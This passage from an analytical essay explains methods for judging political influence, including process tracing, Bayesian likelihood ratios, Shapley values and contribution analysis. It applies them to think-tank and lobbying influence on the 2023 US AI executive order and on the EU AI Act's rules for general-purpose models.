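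- A smoking gun strongly supports the claim if it turns up, but the claim can survive without it. In this case it might be an odd phrase that the draft shares with the memo, along with the memo's mistaken reference to another statute.
- A doubly decisive test confirms the claim and eliminates the alternatives. The sponsor's dated files might show that the sponsor had no plan for such a duty, added it after reading the memo, and heard the idea from nobody else.

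Single tests of the last kind are rare in social science, but several weaker ones can sometimes do the same job together.

How researchers sort clues into these categories depends on what they already believe. Collier gives the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect is timid. Someone who assumes that timid people never commit savage murders will treat his timidity as a failed hoop test and drop him from the inquiry, while someone who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind. Two researchers could likewise disagree about whether an aide might come up with the memo's odd phrase by coincidence.

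### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think that researchers don't need the four categories, because clues differ only in strength and one rule covers them all:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds express how likely the claim seemed before the researcher found a clue, and the posterior odds express how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

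The think tank's memo is again the example, and the figures are invented. Before reading the drafts, a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the memo mattered, or odds of 3 to 7. The researcher then finds that part of the bill matches the memo. A match like this would turn up 60% of the time if the memo mattered and 10% if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is six. Multiplying the odds by six gives 18 to 7, or a probability of 72%.

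Then the researcher learns that a university centre had sent the same office a similar text. A match would now occur 20% of the time even if the memo did nothing, so the likelihood ratio falls to three. This halves the odds to 9 to 7, and the probability of the claim drops from 72% to 56%.

Besides adjusting the ratio, Fairfield and Charman want researchers to name the rival explanations at the start, because "the memo did not matter" covers many different stories and it is hard to say how likely a clue is under all of them at once. If another explanation appears later, they want researchers to begin again with new priors. Rivals may also both be partly right, and Collier's *2019 Addendum* to his article accepts that explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman handle this by dividing the possibilities more finely: mostly the think tank, mostly the university centre, or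 both about equally.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a likelihood ratio of three, someone who started at 10% ends at 25%, while someone who started at 60% ends at 82%. Researchers can report the ratio and let readers supply their own priors. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, as decisive in qualitative research. The original match between the memo and the bill has a ratio of six, or about 8 decibels.

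Befani gives illustrative estimates for three clues that one organisation's publication influenced another institution's strategy. The last two columns below show how confident a researcher who started at 50% should be after finding each clue, or after looking for it without success.

| Clue | Chance of clue if there was influence | Chance of clue if there was none | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
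|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad agreement in content | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Sharing of confidential drafts | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Broad agreement between a law and an AI policy organisation's recommendations is weak evidence that the organisation influenced the law, because many organisations want similar things. But a lack of broad agreement almost rules out influence. Identical text is much stronger evidence of influence, and its absence counts less against it. When an AI policy organisation points to a law that resembles its recommendations, it is usually offering evidence of broad agreement.

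These estimates are matters of judgement, so it is often more honest to give a range than a single figure. If the chance of finding identical text without influence is between 5% and 15%, confidence in influence after finding it is between 77% and 91%. Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a lot of arbitrary judgement. Doing so is still useful when two people disagree, because it shows whether they started from different priors or interpreted the same clue differently.

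### Clues that repeat one another

If clues are independent, a researcher can multiply their likelihood ratios. Befani does this with the three clues in the table to show the method, and confidence rises to almost 99%. But Befani warns that the clues are not really independent. Organisations that share drafts are more likely to agree in content, and documents that agree in content are more likely to share text.

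Treating related clues as independent causes a larger error as the clues accumulate. If each clue is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, one clue raises confidence from 50% to 60%, six independent clues raise it to 92%, and ten raise it to more than 98%. But if the ten clues are interviews with ten aides who all read the same press release, together they are worth little more than one interview, and confidence should stay near 60%.

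Time order doesn't guarantee independence either. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper had already reported in May. The interview can't have affected the article, but the informant may have got the story from the newspaper.

They also recommend treating testimony as evidence that somebody said something, not that it happened. An advocacy group that needs donations would probably claim to have shaped a successful bill whether or not it had. The group's opponents might say the same thing to portray the bill's sponsor as a puppet. When a group's supporters and opponents agree that it is powerful, they may be right, but both have reasons to exaggerate.

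Befani identifies a related bias, which is that evaluators tend to investigate an institution's links with the organisation they are studying more thoroughly than its links with anyone else. A hostile reporter who follows one funder's grants can make the same mistake as a friendly evaluator who studies one grantee. Both will find plenty of contacts but won't know how many contacts other groups had.

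### Why credit does not add up

Even someone who knew exactly what happened might be unable to divide the credit between organisations. An organisation's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose three groups were each necessary for a law to pass: one wrote the text, one won over a committee and one persuaded the governor. Each group could truthfully tell its donors that the law would not exist without it, but adding up the three groups' counterfactual effects would count the same law three times.

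Now suppose two groups campaigned for the law, and either could have got it passed alone. Removing one group changes nothing, because the other would still have succeeded. Neither group has a counterfactual effect on its own, although the law would not have passed if neither had campaigned.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the whole. It imagines the participants joining one at a time, gives each participant the difference it makes on joining, and averages this over every possible order. For *n* participants, the value for participant *i* is:

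*(1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [the result once i has joined − the result just before i joined]*

When the law needs all three groups, it can't pass until the last one joins, so the last one gets the credit. Each group comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. When either of two groups is enough, the first to join gets the credit. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half.

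The result depends heavily on who counts as a participant. Suppose the law needed a particular legislator to sponsor it as well as either of the two groups. The legislator makes the difference in four of the six possible orders, all except the two in which the legislator joins first, and so gets two-thirds of the credit. Each group gets a sixth instead of a half.

| What the law needed | Counterfactual effect | Shapley value |
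|---|---|---|
| Groups A, B and C | 1 for each group | 1/3 for each group |
| Either group A or group B | 0 for each group | 1/2 for each group |
| A legislator and either group A or group B | 1 for the legislator, 0 for each group | 2/3 for the legislator, 1/6 for each group |

Leaving legislators and officials out of a study of outside organisations would give the organisations too much credit. In Baumgartner and colleagues' research on American lobbying, about 40% of the advocates on an issue were government officials.

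The Shapley value is hard to calculate because a researcher must know what would have happened with every combination of participants, including combinations that never existed. There are eight combinations for three participants and 1,024 for ten. A donor also can't rely on it to decide what to fund. If either of two groups could achieve a result alone, each gets half the credit, but a donor could stop funding one of them without changing the result.

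The donor might still want both groups as insurance. If each independently has a 50% chance of getting a law passed, having both raises the chance of a law from 50% to 75%. That increase is the second group's expected contribution when the donor decides, even if the group later turns out to have been unnecessary. A group's contribution can also be negative. Teles and Schmitt point out that early successes can mobilise the opposition and make later change harder, so a group that wins a small law might reduce the chance of a larger one.

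### Asking about contribution instead

Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne set out in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), is a more modest approach. Evaluators use it when they can't test a programme with an experiment, to build a reasonable case that the programme helped without calculating its precise share of the credit. The case needs four kinds of evidence: a plausible account of how the programme should work, proof that it was carried out as planned, signs that the expected results followed, and an assessment of other influences.

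The work has six steps. Evaluators define the question, write out how they expect the programme to cause change, collect existing evidence, assemble a "contribution story", look for new evidence on its weak points, and then revise it. They can repeat the later steps as needed.

Mayne also distinguishes results by how much control a programme has over them. In these terms, a think tank would have direct control over publishing a memo, direct influence over whether an aide uses it, and indirect influence over whether a law passes and how developers behave. It is easy to show that a think tank published a memo, but showing that the memo changed developers' behaviour requires evidence for every step in between. In many of their claims about AI policy organisations, both supporters and critics have good evidence for the early steps but assume the later ones.

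Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from an evaluation consultancy, says contribution analysis is unsuitable for establishing attribution and better suited to describing the roles different groups played. The risk is that evaluators will collect evidence for a plausible story without seriously testing it. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, reduce that risk by combining contribution analysis with process tracing, so that evaluators apply tests like the ones above to each link in the story. Evaluators then measure their confidence that a programme had an impact, instead of measuring the impact itself. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, recommend the same change for policy work, where they think an estimate of one intervention's net effect can't capture everything that affects the outcome.

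### Judging advocates over many years

Teles and Schmitt are more sceptical about evaluating individual campaigns. They compare two US campaigns that used similar methods. The campaign for health care reform lasted decades, survived a major failure in the 1990s and produced a law in 2010. The campaign to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits had well-funded groups, business allies and an Oscar-winning film, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mainly luck, in which case copying the health campaign's tactics would be a mistake.

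They therefore think funders should evaluate organisations over long periods, asking whether they adapt well, whether people in the field trust them and whether they help others succeed. Funders should also judge their grants as a portfolio, because most will fail and a few may matter enormously, and check whether reforms last. The US tax reform of 1986 seemed momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition.

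Teles still held this view in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, where he said that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success". He compared advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers. In his view, advocates need to be ready for the rare moment when they can succeed, but the timing is mostly chance.

This is good advice for a donor but less helpful in a public dispute. The method relies on the trained judgement of people close to the organisations, which outsiders can't easily check. In AI policy, those people often share funders, former employers or investments with the groups they would be judging. Teles and Schmitt recognise part of this problem, noting that competitors may judge each other too harshly and friends too generously. Many AI policy organisations are also only a few years old, so they don't have a long record to judge.

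### What researchers found across many issues

Famous cases are a poor guide to how much lobbying usually achieves, because people hear about the successes. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this by sampling at random from lobbying reports and asking lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

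Policy changed on 41% of the issues. Organisations' resources, including lobbying budgets and campaign contributions, had almost no relationship with whether they got what they wanted. Every correlation was below 0.10, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Businesses with large assets did slightly better. The publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change* reports that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) attributes the weak relationship largely to mixed alliances, in which rich and poor groups work together.

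Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Nearly 100 groups supported a proposal to abolish a 3% tax on telephone services, and there was no organised opposition, but it failed, partly because a weaker economy made Congress less interested. Patience sometimes helped. A proposal for a programme to test infants' hearing circulated in Congress for a decade before it became law, so an evaluator who checked after two years would have recorded a failure.

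These results suggest starting out sceptical of claims that a group influenced AI policy. Most bills fail, so a bill to regulate developers may die even if its opponents had little effect. Passage is less common and is therefore better evidence that supporters made a difference. Once states have AI laws, the status quo favours the groups defending them, because those who want Congress to override the laws are then the ones seeking change.

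The study does not show that money is useless. Spending could help and still not correlate with success if organisations spend most on the hardest fights, or if each side raises money to match the other. The interviews also took place before super PACs existed, and most of the issues got far less attention than AI does now.

Research on AI rules themselves has so far measured what groups tell regulators. Tran and colleagues found that comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many citations as equally long ones from businesses, and that universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These gaps overstate industry's reluctance to supply evidence, though, because trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may leave that work to their associations.

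Evidence in comments to regulators is also sometimes less independent than it looks, because some commenters cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters examined, 38 made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations.

Evidence influences a rule only if officials read it, believe it and change the rule because of it. Tran and colleagues could not test this, because many of the proposals have not yet led to regulation. In one survey they cite, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But other studies they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that is also true of AI, the groups that cite the least may be the most influential, probably through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

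To show that a comment had influence, a researcher would need to trace a specific finding from the comment to the agency's reasoning and then to a changed clause. The researcher would also need to check how many other commenters submitted the same finding.

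## Privately funded advisers and the 2023 US executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report on them to the federal government. As an executive order, it needed no vote in Congress, but the next president could revoke it, and Donald Trump did. Senator Ted Cruz and other critics have argued that think tanks that received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had too much influence over such policies.

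### The money and the placements

According to the Semafor report *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. This included a $2.7 million grant to the think tank Rethink Priorities, which then funded a new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Eric Gastfriend said he was personally funding another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the AI Policy Institute started with anonymous donations from technology and finance.

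RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government for 75 years, received larger sums. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Matheny had founded Georgetown's CSET and worked in Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee" and said its rules stop funders from influencing its findings.

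Open Philanthropy also paid for staff through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon pays fellows' salaries while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, which a 1970 law allows. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence for advanced AI work, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows went to the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

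Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, while valuing ideological diversity.

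These placements are better evidence of access than of influence over the order, because the best-documented ones were in Congress and the White House wrote the order. Private funding for government staff was also not unusual. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office.

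### What developers had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require three kinds of information from companies that were building, or planned to build, powerful general-purpose models:

- their training activities, and how they protected them from attack
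- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company did in response.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

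The main threshold was higher than the estimated computation used to train any leading model of the time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the threshold arbitrary, lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The threshold was about four and a half times the GPT-4 estimate. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the order allowed about one year's growth beyond GPT-4 before the main duty applied.

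Developers did not need permission to train or release a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that they did not have to run red-team tests or adopt security measures either, although having to report on both gave them a reason to avoid looking careless. As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Covington warned clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that agencies could later extend the requirements to more models.

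### Where the ideas came from

The 10^26 figure was public by July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave it in an appendix as an example of a threshold above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. The paper made no definite recommendation. Its case for a computation threshold was that a company can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and that anyone who can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the idea came partly from inside the industry.

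The reporting duty could have come from even more sources, including the developers. *AI labs' statements on governance*, a collection posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes OpenAI's view that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* (2023) proposed a confidential government registry of large training runs.

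Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, sent similar advice to the White House science office on July 7. Their *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2023) recommended that developers report training runs above a threshold and that cloud providers check the identity of their largest customers. Two weeks later, researchers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which had several Open Philanthropy grants, recommended thresholds, customer checks and tracking of large data centres. Their *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) also called for Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI.

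In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, RAND's Matheny (2023) asked senators in March to consider a regulatory framework and tracking of the hardware used for AI. On September 19, his colleague Jeff Alstott gave the Senate six recommendations that were more specific. Two of the three witnesses that day came from RAND and CSET (U.S. Senate, 2023).

*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) included three recommendations on training and releasing powerful models. Its other recommendations covered screening orders for synthetic genes and sharing information about safety problems.

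| Subject | Alstott's recommendation | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Owners report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report them; cloud companies would report foreign customers' large training runs |
| Security of models above 10^26 operations | Developers must maintain responsible security | Developers must describe whatever security they have |
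| Dangerous models | Independent assessors test them, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers share their own test results |

Cruz later wrote that the order captured all six recommendations. The order addressed the subjects of these three but left out the strongest part of each.

Befani would call this similarity only broad agreement. Anyone in the White House could have read the 10^26 figure in Anderljung and colleagues' paper two months before Alstott testified. If RAND had been the only group to suggest it, finding it in the order would have been nearly conclusive evidence that it came from RAND.

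### RAND's disputed role

RAND has acknowledged that it had some part in the order, which is better evidence of its involvement than this resemblance. A RAND spokesperson said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it.

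Cruz had made a stronger claim in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Citing a December 2023 Politico report, he wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the rules on frontier models. He added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Cruz is a hostile source who, in the same letter, accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media. His letter adds little independent evidence for the drafting claim because he relied on Politico for it.

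The two accounts may be compatible. Matheny may have had no personal role even if his staff sent text to the White House. "Technical expertise" could also include draft paragraphs, although most readers would probably not take it that way. RAND's involvement is well established, and it probably supplied wording for section 4. It is much less clear how much of that wording officials kept, though dated drafts from the White House could settle the question.

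Even if RAND drafted much of the order, that would not show that it caused the White House to regulate. If officials asked RAND for help, as RAND says, they had already decided to do something.

### Other reasons for the order

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI one of the most discussed subjects in Congress within a year. That would have put pressure on any administration to act, even without think tanks, but it does not explain why the White House chose reporting requirements and a compute threshold.

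The White House was already working on an executive order by July 21, 2023, according to its fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alstott's September testimony therefore can't have prompted the decision to write one. But in April he had already circulated a licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

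Officials could also build on the companies' promises. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes eight non-binding commitments, including internal and external security testing. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the companies had not settled who would check their work. The order required the largest developers to give the government the results of similar security tests, which was a fairly natural next step.

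Some of the policy in the 2023 order had earlier origins. The rules for foreign cloud customers built on an order Trump issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, about record-keeping on foreign users of American cloud services. The Biden administration had also restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so officials already saw computing power as something they could control.

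However, officials' existing views had some connection to Open Philanthropy's funding. Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls, had come to the White House from CSET, and documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny hired him. Buchanan said that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. If Open Philanthropy was funding people who already agreed with it, the money may have helped make certain experts available for government jobs without changing their views.

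Without RAND, the White House would probably still have issued an order with some reporting requirement, since OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits had suggested one, but the details of section 4 might have been different. The effect of removing all of Open Philanthropy's grants is harder to estimate, because they supported several of the groups and people that could have replaced RAND.

### Did the order constrain developers?

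The order moved policy slightly towards constraint compared with having no rule. Developers had already promised to test their models, so the order mainly let the government demand information about those tests and about training plans.

The licensing plan that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 is the most obvious stronger policy that advisers might have displaced, but it never came close to passing, and some of the funded experts supported licensing themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official who sat on Anthropic's board, had gone further in a personal list of ideas, suggesting export controls on models trained above a compute threshold. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reproduced the list. Muehlhauser and these experts seem to have wanted more regulation than they got.

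Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, raised a different objection, telling Politico that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few other companies could comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, gave the usual reply that rules for frontier models spare smaller companies. That was true of the order's main reporting duty but might not have been true of licensing. There is also little sign that Anthropic was directing its supposed allies on this question. Its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners".

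Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried about distraction from present harms because he thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation. That may have been a fair worry about Congress, but the 2023 executive order covered discrimination, fraud and workers' jobs as well as dangerous models.

None of this gives much reason to think the order slowed development. Seven months after it was signed, Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that regulation did not seem to have changed the companies' long-term ambitions. His evidence was mainly a report that OpenAI and Meta were about to release more capable models, which can't show how fast they would have moved without the order. But the order gave officials no power to stop a training run, and complying with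 it would have cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months.

The idea of a compute threshold outlasted the order. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which also used one to define which models it covered. The governor vetoed the bill, but later state laws took up the approach. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) that the compute measure was already starting to become obsolete, because developers were getting more out of smaller models. One estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling a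 language model's training computation every nine months. At that rate, a model trained just under the threshold when Trump revoked the order could have matched one trained with about three times as much computation when Biden signed it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by a formula to deal with this problem, but the order left updates to the Commerce Department.

The government also kept a body for testing AI. The order had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, and the department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do this work. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Daily Signal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no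 longer be limited by these standards", but that CAISI would still evaluate commercial systems and keep them secure.

Trump issued his own order on advanced models in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order covers models based on classified tests of their hacking ability, rather than the amount of computation used to train them.

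## General-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo than Biden's order, which his successor revoked with a signature. Companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models can face fines. People can adapt these models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to many tasks. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, left them almost entirely out of its first version. Rules for them were added during negotiations with the Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament.

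### Why the first draft left models out

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put few conditions on most others. Systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and border control, would need a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before they went on sale.

This approach relied on each system having an "intended purpose". A program that ranks job applicants has one, but a language model that can rank applicants, translate and write code does not. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares regulating such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns,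 2023).

In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, made the omission explicit. Its draft, summarised in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), added an Article 52a under which selling a general-purpose system would not in itself create any duty. A company that adapted the system for a high-risk use would have to do all the compliance work.

### The campaign to include them

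The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark, is best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. It was already working on the AI Act in August 2021, when it published *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, almost four months before the Slovenian draft. According to one summary of the paper, FLI wanted a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses.

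Tegmark made the argument at a parliamentary hearing on March 21, 2022. He compared a European company building on an American model to Airbus buying an engine it could not look inside, then being solely liable when the plane crashed. Science Business' *EU Artificial Intelligence Act not futureproof, experts warn MEPs* (2022) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch campaign group, also criticised the exemption. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the law, wanted "as few exclusions as possible", according to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. FLI mostly argued for fairness to European businesses and did not ask the EU to slow AI development.

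France, which chaired the Council next, deleted the Slovenian exemption on May 13. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes three new articles, 4a to 4c, that impose duties on providers of general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses.

FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), also from May, proposed Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. The paper mentions that France was already considering an Article 4a, and its definition of a general-purpose system repeats the Slovenian draft's list of functions almost word for word. The matching text therefore shows that FLI borrowed from the Council, and is no evidence that the Council borrowed from FLI.

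FLI's proposal was also stricter than France's. FLI wanted an outside body to help assess every general-purpose system before it went on sale, while France would have let providers assess their own systems.

| Date | What happened to the text | What outside groups and companies wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Apr–Aug 2021 | Commission proposes rules based on uses | FLI asks for assessment of all intended uses |
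| Nov 2021 | Slovenian draft exempts general-purpose systems | |
| Mar–May 2022 | French draft brings many of them in | FLI asks for duties on developers and outside assessment |
| Jul–Oct 2022 | Governments negotiate | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI oppose high-risk duties; FLI and civil society groups ask for duties before release |
| Dec 2022 | Council includes the systems but leaves the details for later | |
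| Jun 2023 | Parliament proposes duties for "foundation models" | Companies seek narrower duties |
| Nov–Dec 2023 | Three governments resist; negotiators agree on binding rules | Mistral and Aleph Alpha seek lighter rules |

Many other organisations took a similar position to FLI. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records an October 2022 letter in which ten civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, supported duties on developers. The following month, Mozilla (2022) warned that the proposals could leave small companies with the burden of compliance. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers from AI Now, Mozilla and other organisations published a brief with 57 further signatories, which Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* announced. AI Now often disagrees with groups that emphasise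 catastrophe, but it wanted much the same thing as FLI on this question.

### What the American companies asked for

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that some requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote that the Act needed no section on them. In a September 2022 paper, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), OpenAI argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) publicised the paper and contrasted it with the company's public calls for regulation. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

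Trade associations made the same case. BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft created, circulated a letter against the rules. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign it, because small businesses would inherit the duties that large developers avoided. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter, though it says that sponsors have no vote and that its positions come from its member associations.

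Corporate Europe Observatory, which published Schyns's report, obtained much of this evidence through freedom of information requests. The observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and thinks lawmakers should shut out large technology companies as they have tobacco companies. It also argues that talk of existential risk gave these companies political access and distracted from present harms.

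Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI that members of the European Parliament had reported by mid-January 2023, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had 28, Microsoft 14 and the consumer group BEUC 18. The organisation's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that the industry share rose to two-thirds in 2023, when OpenAI had seven meetings. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 AI meetings that year with industry and 12 with civil society.

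These counts are incomplete because most members of Parliament could choose whether to report a meeting. They are also weak evidence of whose lobbying succeeded. The law covers general-purpose models even though FLI was not among the ten organisations with the most meetings in the earlier count.

In 2023 Google and Microsoft asked negotiators to remove a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. They largely failed, because the final Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts from the rules on testing models, and the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The companies did better on this point, because the Act requires tests but lets developers run them internally.

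### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the lead members of Parliament proposed in March 2023 to treat systems like it as high-risk. Conservatives such as Axel Voss thought this would cover many harmless activities. In June, Parliament settled on a milder position that would require developers of foundation models, its term for adaptable models trained on broad data, to address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A Stanford study found that developers mostly did not meet the proposed requirements at the time, so they would have had to do new work to comply.

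European developers then joined the opposition. Mistral, a French company founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, its co-founding adviser and a former French digital minister, argued that Parliament's text would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter against the rules, and 150 companies signed it. Aleph Alpha was Germany's main hope for a domestic competitor.

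In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reports. According to Euractiv (2023), the codes would initially have carried no sanctions. The paper argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted by TechInformed). Microsoft had told the Commission almost the same thing in March, but the Commission's own 2021 proposal had also taken nearly the same position, so the similarity is only weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the paper.

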